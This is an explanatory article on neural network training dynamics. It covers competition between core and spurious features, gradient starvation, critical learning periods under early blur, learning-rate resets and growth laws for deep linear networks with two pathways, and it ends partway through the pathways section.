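# How early a neural network settles on a feature, and whether the choice can be reversed

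## What does it mean for a network's choice of feature to be fixed?

A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training sets the weights from examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Because each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random cropping or flipping of the images, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights even on the same data. Researchers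 call the randomness from example order and image alterations SGD noise.

Nothing in this procedure specifies which property of the input the network should use. A feature is any property that the network can compute and use to predict the label, and most datasets contain several that predict the same labels. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) takes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can score well by classifying the background. If the task is to recognise the bird, the bird is the core feature and the background a spurious one, which merely tends to agree with the label. (If the task were to recognise habitats, it would be the other way round.)

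### Why features compete

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, each showing a coloured object and carrying one of two labels. The object's shape always indicates the right label, while its colour indicates the right label in 950 images and the wrong one in the other 50. Those 50 images are the conflict examples, and their share of the training set, 0.05, is the minority fraction λ.

A very small model is enough to show the competition. Let *s* be +1 or −1 according to the label that the shape suggests, let *c* be the same for colour, and let the output be *f* = *as* + *bc*, with two weights *a* and *b* that start at zero. The correct label *y* is also +1 or −1. The usual loss for such a task, cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−*yf*)), and its slope with respect to *f* has the size

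*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(*yf*)),

which equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This is the residual error on that image, the part of the target not yet explained. The push on each weight is a sum of residuals, counted as positive where the feature is right and negative where it is wrong. At the start *r* is ½ on every image, so the push on shape is 500 and the push on colour is 475 − 25 = 450.

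When the two signals are equally strong, shape leads from the first step. If the colour signal is ten times as strong in the input, so that *c* is +10 or −10, the push on *b* grows tenfold and each unit of *b* moves the output ten times as far. Colour's contribution now grows 90 times as fast as shape's. It levels off when colour alone gives the label it favours a probability of 95%. The residual is then 0.05 on each of the 950 agreeing images and 0.95 on each of the 50 conflict examples, which comes to 47.5 for each group. These sums cancel for colour but add up to 95 for shape, down from 500 at the start, so shape has little gradient left because colour already accounts for most of the labels.

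In networks trained with cross-entropy, examples that one feature already classifies correctly contribute little gradient towards learning any other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) worked out the theory for these networks.

### Predictive advantage and availability

In the example, shape alone predicts 100% of the training labels and colour alone predicts 95%, so shape has a predictive advantage of five percentage points. Colour has greater availability, which means that the network can extract it more easily, regardless of how well it predicts the labels.

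The distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which used datasets where the two could be set independently. Each example started from two hidden numbers, one per feature. A feature's predictivity was the probability that the sign of its number matched the label. Hermann and colleagues made a feature more available by multiplying its number by a larger factor before mixing both numbers into a 100-dimensional input, or less available by passing its number through layers of random nonlinear functions. When the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more than the statistically optimal classifier did on a rival with a predictivity of 0.85 and a signal 64 times as strong. The optimal classifier is the baseline because the two features were correlated and some use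 of the less predictive one was justified. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear networks showed almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In images, drawing the less predictive object larger had the same effect.

The concept of availability can become circular. Hermann and colleagues found that a network uses the background in photographs of birds more than its predictivity warrants, and they infer from this that the background is more available. Availability inferred this way can't then explain the use, so it is better to measure it beforehand. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well a simple classifier could read colour, shape and texture from the inner layers of an untrained image network. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture, and when two of these predicted the label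 equally well, training favoured the one that had been easier to read. For realistic data, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure based on how closely a labelling aligns with the directions in which a network learns fastest.

### Reading reliance off conflict examples

A network that uses colour has an ordinary accuracy of 95%, and one that uses shape has 100%, so this measure barely distinguishes them. On conflict examples, where colour and shape indicate different labels, they score 0% and 100%. The test should use new conflict examples, because a large network may memorise the 50 in its training set. If a network classifies 40 of 50 new conflict images by colour and 10 by shape, its reliance on shape is 10/50, or 0.2.

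Vision research uses the same ratio. Each image in the standard benchmark combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shape bias is the number of correct shape answers divided by the total number of correct shape and texture answers (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026). Images for which the network predicts neither class are excluded.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that a forced choice between two cues ignores others, such as colour, and confuses what is salient with what the network depends on. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction more precise. It argues that conflict images show which cue wins when cues disagree, but that finding out how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue requires removing it and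 measuring how much performance drops. To study competition between features, we need to know which cue wins, but a network that follows colour on every conflict image may still make some use of shape on other images.

### Weights, representation, behaviour

"Fixed" can describe the weights, the representation or the behaviour, and papers on early training do not all mean the same one.

Loosely speaking, the weights are fixed when further training no longer moves them out of one region of low error. The usual test is linear mode connectivity, which involves averaging two trained networks weight by weight, in every proportion, and checking whether the error rises. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat a rise of less than two percentage points above the two networks' mean error as no rise.

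A network's representation is the pattern of activity in its inner layers. The representation keeps a feature if a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, can recover the feature. It is fixed for that feature when further training neither adds nor removes the feature. The network's behaviour is fixed when its answers on conflict examples stop changing.

A network can classify all 50 conflict images by colour and still encode shape. If only its last layer is retrained, on a few images in which colour is useless, its behaviour flips while its representation stays the same. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this is realistic. They trained networks on bird photographs whose background matched the bird either 95% or 100% of the time. Accuracy on the worst-off combination of bird and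 background was 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. With the background replaced by plain grey, accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so the networks had learned the bird features but gave them too little weight.

Those networks had already trained on a large general image collection, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object below. Some scored 0% on images with mismatched halves, yet a probe could still recover the harder object accurately. The probe failed only when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the object was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. Hermann and Lampinen found that when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training left shape less recoverable from some layers than before training.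 According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), the core feature survives when its noise is much smaller than the spurious feature's noise.

A network's representation can also change while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose some units encode shape but the last layer ignores them. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, will slowly remove the connections that feed those units. The network's answers never change, and the error is constant along the straight line between its earlier and later weights, but the representation no longer encodes shape. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a milder change, in which an easy feature's share of the activity kept growing long after the network had fully learned it.

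Two networks can share a region of weights and still behave differently. For example, one might side with colour on 40 of 50 conflict images and the other on 10. If these are their only errors on a 1,000-image test set with the same mix of images as the training set, their error rates are 4% and 1%, with a mean of 2.5%. If the error along the path between them in weight space never exceeds 4%, it rises only 1.5 points above that mean and they count as connected, although they disagree on at least 30 of the 50 conflict images. The smaller the minority fraction, the less such a difference affects the average error.

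Conversely, renumbering the hidden units of a colour-following network, along with their connections, changes its weights but not its answers on any image or the information in its activity. Averaging the old and new weights will still usually produce a network that performs badly. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that, after correcting for such symmetries, two networks with no linear connection between them do use different features. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) similarly found that language models relying on crude word-overlap rules were not linearly connected to those that generalised better, though a curved path of low loss joined them. The region a network's weights occupy is therefore evidence of which feature it uses, but only a proxy for it.

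### Branching and switching

Researchers use branching experiments to find out when a choice becomes fixed. They train a network for *k* steps, copy it, and finish training the copies on the same data with different SGD noise. If five of ten copies made at step 100 end up following colour and the other five follow shape, the choice was still open at step 100. If all ten copies made at step 500 follow colour, the choice was fixed by then, at least as far as noise can affect it. Repeating this for many values of *k* shows when the choice became fixed. Frankle and colleagues compare their copies by linear mode connectivity, a procedure they call instability analysis, so they measure when the network settles on a region of weights. Measuring when its behaviour becomes fixed would require testing the same copies on conflict images.

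A switching experiment changes the data instead. The network first trains on a reversed version of the example, in which colour is right on all 1,000 images and shape on 950. At step *k*, the experimenter replaces this set with the original, where shape is the better predictor, and continues training. The experiment tests whether the network switches to shape and whether it ends up like a network trained only on the original set. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports experiments of the same form, with training on blurred images before sharp ones, though blurring degrades the data rather than promoting a rival feature.

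Branching tests whether chance can still alter the outcome, while switching tests whether a change in the data can. The two tests may well give different results. Ten copies may all follow colour simply because the data keep rewarding colour, and a switch might overturn that within a few steps. If branching alone shows that the outcome is "determined" early, we still don't know whether changing the data could reverse it.

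### Permanent or only slow

In the small model above, colour had levelled off and the push on shape had dropped to 95. A report based on training up to that point would describe a network that follows colour on all 50 conflict examples, with a loss that has nearly stopped falling. With further training, shape's weight keeps growing because the push on it is not zero. Colour's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.8, and when shape's contribution also reaches 1.8, the network switches from colour to shape on the conflict examples. This takes tens of times as long as colour's initial rise.

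Without the 50 conflict examples, colour is right on every image. The two features' contributions then grow in a constant ratio of 100 to 1 in colour's favour, and no amount of further training changes which feature determines the network's answer when they conflict. Early in training, this run looks like the one that includes the conflict examples.

The literature on gradient starvation uses both meanings. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* describes how a frequent feature makes the network learn a rarer one more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* defines starvation at the optimum of the loss, however long training takes to reach it. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at that optimum. The paper demonstrates this with a two-layer network trained on points that one coordinate separates by a narrow margin. The network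 ignored the other coordinate, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser changed that.

Real networks with some conflict examples in their data fall in between, and theory gives no general guarantee about them. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that when the spurious feature agreed with the core one on only about 60% of examples (a minority fraction of roughly 0.4), the network relied on it less as it learned the core feature. When the agreement was high, the network still relied on the spurious feature after extended training, but that result may not hold in a run ten times longer. A flat curve isn't good evidence by itself either, since many training schedules cut the step size towards the end, which flattens everything. A better test is to keep the step size up and count again later how many conflict images the network classifies by colour. If the count falls from 45 to 40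 to 36, the choice isn't permanent.

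## What happens when a network gets degraded data early in training?

The idea that early experience can settle an outcome for good comes from biology. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens shut for at least a month. Over 98% of the neurons they then recorded in the primary visual cortex did not respond to that eye, according to the review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. When they kept both eyes shut, more than half of the cells still responded to both, so the damage seemed to come from competition with the open eye and not simply from disuse. According to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, kittens are susceptible from the fourth week of life through the eighth and safe after the third month. Biologists call such a window a critical period. Another review, *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, disputes the late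 start. It says that closing an eye before the fourth week also disturbs development, but that the usual measure misses the effect.

Achille and colleagues asked whether image classifiers have critical periods too, although classifiers do not age. A network's critical period is a window of training in which a temporary change, called a deficit, has an effect that later normal training does not remove. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. For the first *t*₀ epochs (passes through the training set), they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail much as a cataract does. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs, the same number that the control network received. Networks still being trained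 on blurred images after epoch 40 to 60 ended with much higher error than the control, up to three times as high.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, midway through the phase when accuracy normally climbs fastest. Late in training, it had little or no effect.

### Which deficits do lasting harm

The controls are more informative about the choice of feature than the main result. Turning every image upside down in the early epochs had no lasting effect on accuracy, and neither did permuting the labels (for example, labeling every dog a ship). An upside-down photograph contains the same kinds of edges and textures as an upright one, so the network can keep most of what it has learned. Undoing a permutation of the labels requires changing only the last layer.

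Achille and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise, which forced the network to memorise a label for each pattern. This did cause lasting damage, but less than blur did. Their explanation is that noise teaches the network nothing about photographs, whereas blur teaches it, wrongly, that photographs contain no fine structure. (There is a parallel in animals, where rearing in complete darkness lengthens the critical period and does less harm than partial deprivation.)

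*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the experiment with standard image corruptions at different severities, and the results fit this explanation fairly well. Changes in brightness or colour saturation did no measurable harm. Of three corruptions, noise added to the images was the most harmful at moderate severity after 140 epochs of deficit, but the least harmful at extreme severity. Pawlak expects the harm to shrink once a corruption has removed everything that distinguishes the classes. So the most damaging data seem to be those that still let the network predict the labels, but from fewer features.

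Achille and colleagues published pictures of the filters in the network's first layer. After normal training, many filters responded to fine detail. A network trained only on blurred images had only smooth filters, and one that switched from blurred to sharp images after the critical period did not learn the finer ones. In this experiment, the early blur appears to have done lasting damage to the representation, at least in the first layer, as well as to the accuracy.

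Gradient starvation may be the mechanism, since coarse features already account for most of the labels by the time the sharp images arrive. Under the simplest version of this explanation, networks with a blur deficit would have smaller gradients in their first layers late in training, but the measured gradients were no smaller and, if anything, larger. This doesn't rule out gradient starvation, because large gradients don't necessarily push the filters to become finer.

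### Depth, optimiser and weight decay

Achille and colleagues then varied the network and the training method. A ResNet, whose shortcut connections let gradients reach the lower layers easily, had an even sharper critical period than the plain convolutional network, which makes vanishing gradients an unlikely cause. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits also had one, so neither convolution nor natural images are necessary. The same blur did more damage to deeper convolutional networks. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same dependence on depth in networks with no nonlinear units, where two input pathways compete to learn each feature.

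Replacing SGD with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, changed little. Without weight decay the critical period was shorter and sharper, and stronger weight decay lengthened it. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows convergence and prevents the upper layers from compensating for the deficit, so the lower layers keep learning new features.

They also tried a constant learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each training step. In their main experiments the rate shrank by 3% every epoch, so the network might have failed to recover because its steps were tiny by the time the sharp images arrived. With a constant rate, the critical period became longer but did not disappear. They concluded that the shrinking rate could not be the explanation.

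### Fisher information and lost plasticity

To find out what closes the window, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. Let *p*<sub>w</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for image *x*. A small change *δ* in the weights shifts these probabilities, and the size of the shift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities) is proportional to *δ*·*Fδ*. The matrix *F* is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to compute, so they used its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

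tr(*F*) = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y∼p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)</sub> ‖∇<sub>w</sub> log *p*<sub>w</sub>(*y*|*x*)‖².

To estimate the trace of the Fisher information matrix, one takes an image, draws a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, and squares the gradient's length. The trace is the average over many such draws, and the true labels aren't used. Changing or deleting a weight with low Fisher information hardly affects the output, so Achille and colleagues treat the trace as a measure of effective connectivity, or of how much information the weights hold about the training data.

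In a normal run, the trace rose steeply while accuracy was climbing, then fell once accuracy levelled off, even though accuracy still improved slightly. Its curve closely resembled that of sensitivity to blur. In a network first trained on blurred images, the trace rose further and stayed high after the blur had ended. Achille and colleagues attribute this to the network memorising images that it could not classify any other way.

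They also computed the trace layer by layer. Normally it is largest in the middle layers. Blur shifts it towards the top layers, because the small and medium-sized structures that the middle layers would process are missing. The middle layers regained part of their share if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if it ended late. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of "Information Plasticity". In their geometric picture, the network passes through narrow, sharply curved regions of the loss early on and then enters a wide valley, where it stays trapped if the data change afterwards.

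The trace's rise and fall is weak evidence that it causes the critical period rather than merely peaking at the same time, because a model with only two weights shows the same pattern. Let the output be *f* = *abx*, with the probability of one label *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*f*)). The trace is then *p*(1 − *p*)(*a*² + *b*²)*x*². If *x* = 1 and *a* and *b* grow together from 0.1 to 2.45 as the model learns, the trace goes from 0.005 up to about 0.45 and back down to 0.03. It rises because each weight has more influence when the other is larger, and it falls because a confident prediction makes *p*(1 − *p*) small. This happens even though the model has only one feature and so cannot neglect another. Any deep network that learns quickly and then becomes confident is likely to show the same rise and fall. The close match with blur sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Achille and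 colleagues fitted one curve to the other with three free constants, and both curves have a single peak at about the same epoch.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, ran a more direct test by manipulating the trace. Training with a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small makes the trace rise sharply early on and lowers the final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 76.9% with a well-chosen rate and 71.3% with a small one. Adding a penalty on the trace to the loss raised the small-rate result to 79.7%, but the penalty had to start early to work. This is good evidence that something the penalty affects in the first epochs influences final accuracy. However, the researchers think the penalty helps by slowing the memorisation of mislabelled examples, and they did not study deficits or test which features the network used.

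Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that networks whose Fisher information trace peaked higher had better accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92. The trace at the end of training predicted accuracy poorly (correlation 0.29, not statistically significant). They note that the result for the peak conflicts with the blur experiments, where more Fisher information went with worse accuracy, and suggest that both too much and too little may be harmful.

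The conflict may simply result from how batch normalisation and weight decay interact. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network so that the overall size of the weights before it has no effect on the output. Halving those weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles their gradients, which quadruples their part of the trace. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it can raise the trace without the network learning anything more. On this evidence, the trace is a decent indicator of when a network is learning fast, but it doesn't explain why the window closes.

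### Resetting the learning rate

If a network has permanently lost its plasticity, no change to the training procedure should restore it. Pawlak's replication tested this with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, using images pixelated enough to imitate the original blur. Accuracies were about one percentage point lower than in the original work, but the damage followed the same pattern. Pawlak then repeated the runs and reset the learning rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp images, which almost eliminated the gap to the control. Lower reset values repaired less of the damage. Resetting to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of pixelated images, when the ordinary schedule would still have been well above that value, widened the gap. For networks that had started on a small subset of clean images, resetting to 0.1 closed the gap completely.

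Pawlak recommends a cyclic learning rate, one that goes up again from time to time, although a single reset was enough here. Raising the rate helps so much because a rate that shrinks by 3% per epoch is down to 4.8% of its starting value after 100 blurred epochs. All the epochs that follow, however many there are, then add up to about 1.6 epochs at the starting rate, compared with 33 for the control network. The claim that no amount of additional training can undo the damage is much weaker under such a schedule, because additional training soon has almost no effect.

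The constant-rate experiment shows that the effect of blur survives many small steps. Every network in it got sharp-image training with steps of the same size, and a gap still remained. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the normal starting rate for that network, and the shrinking schedule doesn't get that low until about epoch 128. Golatkar and colleagues, two of whom had also run the blur experiments, later tried a constant rate of 0.001. Their test error was almost twice as high as with a shrinking rate, and they called those runs inconclusive. Pawlak tested whether the effect survives large steps, and for the most part it did not.

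After a reset, the network trains on sharp images just as the control network does, except that it starts from weights shaped by blurred images instead of random ones. That starting point causes the small gap that remains between the two networks. In the terms used for the choice between colour and shape, most of the damage was slow to change rather than permanent, and how slow depended on the learning rate.

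Large training steps alter the whole network. They could repair it by adding fine filters to those it already has, or by largely erasing the early training and starting over. Pawlak reports accuracy but not filters, so either is possible. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to correct one feature and keep the rest.

### Early blur as a curriculum

Human infants also start with blurred vision, and some researchers believe this helps them. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, turned the idea into a training schedule and presented it as a challenge to the critical-period account. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained on strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, mildly blurred ones for 27, and mostly sharp ones for the remaining 160. The schedule replays earlier blur levels throughout, so about 20% of the images remain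 blurred until the end.

They tested the networks on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and frost. For a ResNet-18, the error rates in per cent were as follows.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43 | 24.60 |
| Blur curriculum with replay | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| 20 epochs of blur, then only sharp images | 20.21 | 23.52 |

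The curriculum made the network much more robust, cutting error on corrupted images by seven points, with a modest rise in error on clean images. The rise was larger for a deeper ResNet-56, from 6.55% to 10.37%. Raj and Gandhi credit the early period without fine detail, but blurring a random 20% of the images throughout training achieved 6.6 of the seven points, with less harm to clean accuracy. Seeing some blurred images therefore explains most of the benefit, and their order adds little. The test corruptions also include several kinds of blur, so the network had trained on similar images.

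In the last row of the table, 20 epochs of blur followed by 180 epochs of sharp images almost quadrupled the error on clean images. This is odd, because in the experiments by Achille and colleagues the damage became severe only when the blur lasted beyond epoch 40 to 60, and even then the error at most tripled. Raj and Gandhi suggest that the network forgot what it had learned from blurred images. That could explain a high error on blurred images, but it is hard to see why it should raise the error on sharp ones, which the network had been training on for 180 epochs. The result needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

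An older pair of studies shows the same problem with controls. Vogelsang and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones did better across a range of blur levels than one trained only on sharp faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, reproduced this result but found that a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp faces from the start did better than the one that saw blurred faces first. They also trained two networks for 500 epochs on the same mixture, and the one that had first trained for 250 extra epochs on blurred images did worse. Here too, early blur had an effect that 500 later epochs did not remove, even though they included many sharp images.

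The curriculum results are broadly consistent with the critical-period experiments, since both show that early blur reduces accuracy on sharp images somewhat. The two lines of work differ in whether they treat the resulting preference for coarse features as damage, which depends on the images the network will later process. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the curriculum approach to models that learn from unlabelled videos, with stages for colour, sharpness and motion, and also reports greater robustness to corrupted images.

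### When regularisation stops mattering

Golatkar and colleagues asked whether the timing of regularisation matters in the same way as the timing of blur. Regularisation covers measures that help a network do well on new data, and they studied weight decay and data augmentation by random cropping and flipping. They trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

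Switching regularisation off after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm, and in one network, switching it off at epoch 75 even improved the result. Starting late was much worse. When weight decay began only at epoch 50, the final error was 7% instead of 5%, even though the network then trained with weight decay for the remaining 150 epochs. Applying weight decay for only 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 points when those were epochs 0 to 50, by 1.39 points for epochs 25 to 75, and by only 0.24 points for epochs 50 to 100. Data augmentation was about equally useful at any time.

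The learning-rate schedule again explains part of this. In standard SGD, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the current learning rate, so if the rate falls by 3% per epoch, weight decay applies about 4.6 times as much shrinking in the first 50 epochs as in the next 50. But the benefit was eight times as large, so timing seems to matter apart from the schedule's effect.

The weights could still change after the critical period. When Golatkar and colleagues switched weight decay on or off late in training, the weights moved considerably, but the test error stayed the same. They conclude that early training brings the network into a region with many solutions of similar quality, and that later changes only move it within that region. Two such solutions could still give different outputs on conflict examples.

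Neither study offers a way to tell, during a run, that the window has closed. Fukase, Gama and colleagues propose one in *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), to save computing time. They trained networks on three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch and wanted to know when one copy would be enough. To find the true answer for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, they tested a switch to one copy at every possible epoch, completing all 200 runs. Switching at epoch 24 or later gave accuracy close to that of using three copies throughout, and slightly better networks appeared only when the switch came at about epoch 60 or later.

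The detector tracks the cosine distance between the current and initial weights, which grows quickly at first and then more slowly. It scales the distance and the epoch number by their maximum values, fits a line to five epochs at a time, and marks the end of the period when the slope drops below 45 degrees. On the ResNet-32 this happened at epoch 24. With a larger ResNet-50, cutting augmentation at the detected point roughly halved training time and lowered accuracy by 0.32 points on CIFAR-10, but by 2.36 points on CIFAR-100.

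Unlike most of the experiments above, this one kept the learning rate constant for the first 100 epochs, so a shrinking rate can't explain why the period ended at epoch 24. The exact epoch is less reliable, because the 45-degree threshold came from initial trials and the exhaustive check covered only one network on one dataset. The rule also divides the epoch number by the planned length of the run, so planning for 400 epochs instead of 200 would usually put the end of the period later, even if the network behaved identically.

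### What accuracy reveals about the chosen feature

Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test images, but accuracy alone can't distinguish between several possible causes of a drop. After early blur, a network may be unable to detect fine detail. It may detect fine detail but give it too little weight in the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds and backgrounds. Or it may have memorised more of its training set and learned every feature somewhat worse. The filter pictures favour the first explanation for the original blur experiment, and the persistently high Fisher information is compatible with the third.

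A network can change its preferred feature without losing any accuracy, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two networks rely on the same feature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, measured the preference directly, using images whose shape and texture conflict. Their curriculum gradually improves sharpness, contrast and colour over the whole of training, following data on human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with normal training classified 63.0% of ordinary test images correctly and had a shape bias of 0.34, which means it mostly followed texture. With one version of the curriculum, accuracy was 65.0% and shape bias was 0.70, which means the network mostly followed shape.

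The contrast component contributed more than blur. In another version of the curriculum, all three components together raised the shape bias to 0.85, contrast alone raised it to 0.73, and blur alone raised it only to 0.41. Order also mattered, since the network chose by shape less often when Lu and colleagues shuffled the same degradations in time. The preference for shape was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months, roughly the tenth epoch, and stayed fairly stable from then on. The network seems to have settled on shape early, but the curriculum was still running, so the preference may have lasted because the data kept favouring shape. Most of the figures also come from a single training run per model.

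One of Pawlak's side experiments comes closest to showing competition between features. Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes during the deficit phase, then gave the network sharp images of every class. When five of the ten classes had been degraded, the finished network often confused a formerly degraded class with an always-clean one, in both directions, but did not confuse the always-clean classes with each other. Gradient starvation would explain this well. During the deficit phase, image quality alone is enough to tell which half of the classes an image belongs to, so training does little to make the network learn what else distinguishes, for example, a degraded cat from a sharp dog. The network still has to learn the real differences between two sharp classes, because image quality doesn't separate them. According to Pawlak, overall accuracy can remain high in such cases,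 and raising the learning rate again does less to repair them.

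## Why can a small head start decide which part of a network learns a feature?

An image classifier has millions of weights that all affect one another, so nobody can solve the equations that govern its training. Deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, are simple enough to solve. Such a network can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that these networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as nonlinear networks do.

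Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, placed several of these chains side by side. Each chain, or pathway, receives the whole input, and the network adds their outputs together. Kleinman and colleagues adopted this design with two pathways and blocked one of them for part of training, much as Hubel and Wiesel had closed one eye of a kitten. Both groups wanted to know which pathway ends up carrying which feature.

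### A growth law for two pathways

Here, a feature is a pattern linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, finds these patterns in the training data and assigns each a strength *S*. Both groups trained on the same small task, in which the network receives one of eight items and must output its properties. Each item has one property common to all eight, one it shares with three others, one it shares with a single partner and one of its own. The strongest feature is what all eight items have in common. The next three split the items into groups of four and then into pairs, and the four weakest distinguish the partners within each pair.

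With suitable starting weights, the network learns each feature independently of the rest, so it is enough to follow one. Let *K*<sub>a</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> be the strengths with which pathways A and B carry the feature. The residual error is then *S* − *K*<sub>a</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>. Each pathway has *D* layers of weights, which is its depth. Suppose that all layers of a pathway have the same weight *w* for this feature, so that *K* = *w*<sup>*D*</sup>. (Layers that start equal stay equal if the training steps are small.) The loss is half the squared error, and the push on one layer is the residual multiplied by the weights of the other *D* − 1 layers:

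d*w*<sub>a</sub>/d*t* = *w*<sub>a</sub><sup>*D*−1</sup> (*S* − *K*<sub>a</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

Since *K*<sub>a</sub> = *w*<sub>a</sub><sup>*D*</sup>, the pathway's strength changes *D* · *w*<sub>a</sub><sup>*D*−1</sup> times as fast as the weight of a single layer. Multiplying the two and writing the result in terms of *K*<sub>a</sub> gives the growth law

d*K*<sub>a</sub>/d*t* = *D* · *K*<sub>a</sub><sup>2−2/*D*</sup> · (*S* − *K*<sub>a</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>),

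and the same holds for B with the letters exchanged. Kleinman and colleagues give the version for a single pathway, where the residual is just *S* − *K*.

Dividing one pathway's growth law by the other's removes the residual:

d*K*<sub>a</sub>/d*K*<sub>b</sub> = (*K*<sub>a</sub>/*K*<sub>b</sub>)<sup>2−2/*D*</sup>.

How the two pathways divide the feature depends only on their current strengths and the depth. The residual affects both pathways equally, so it changes only how fast they grow.

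### How depth turns a lead into a monopoly

Suppose that *S* is 10, A starts with a strength of 0.02 and B with 0.01, and training continues until the residual is zero. Neither paper reports this example, and its numbers come from solving the growth law. At each depth, some combination of the two strengths stays constant throughout training. That constant and the condition that the final strengths add up to 10 determine the final strengths of A and B.

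| Depth | What stays constant | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *K*<sub>a</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub> | 5.005 | 4.995 |
| 2 | *K*<sub>a</sub> / *K*<sub>b</sub> | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1/∛*K*<sub>b</sub> − 1/∛*K*<sub>a</sub> | 9.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1/√*K*<sub>b</sub> − 1/√*K*<sub>a</sub> | 9.905 | 0.095 |
| Unlimited | 1/*K*<sub>b</sub> − 1/*K*<sub>a</sub> | 9.98 | 0.02 |

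For depth 4, the constant is 1/√0.01 − 1/√0.02, or about 2.93. The strengths 9.905 and 0.095 give the same value and add up to 10.

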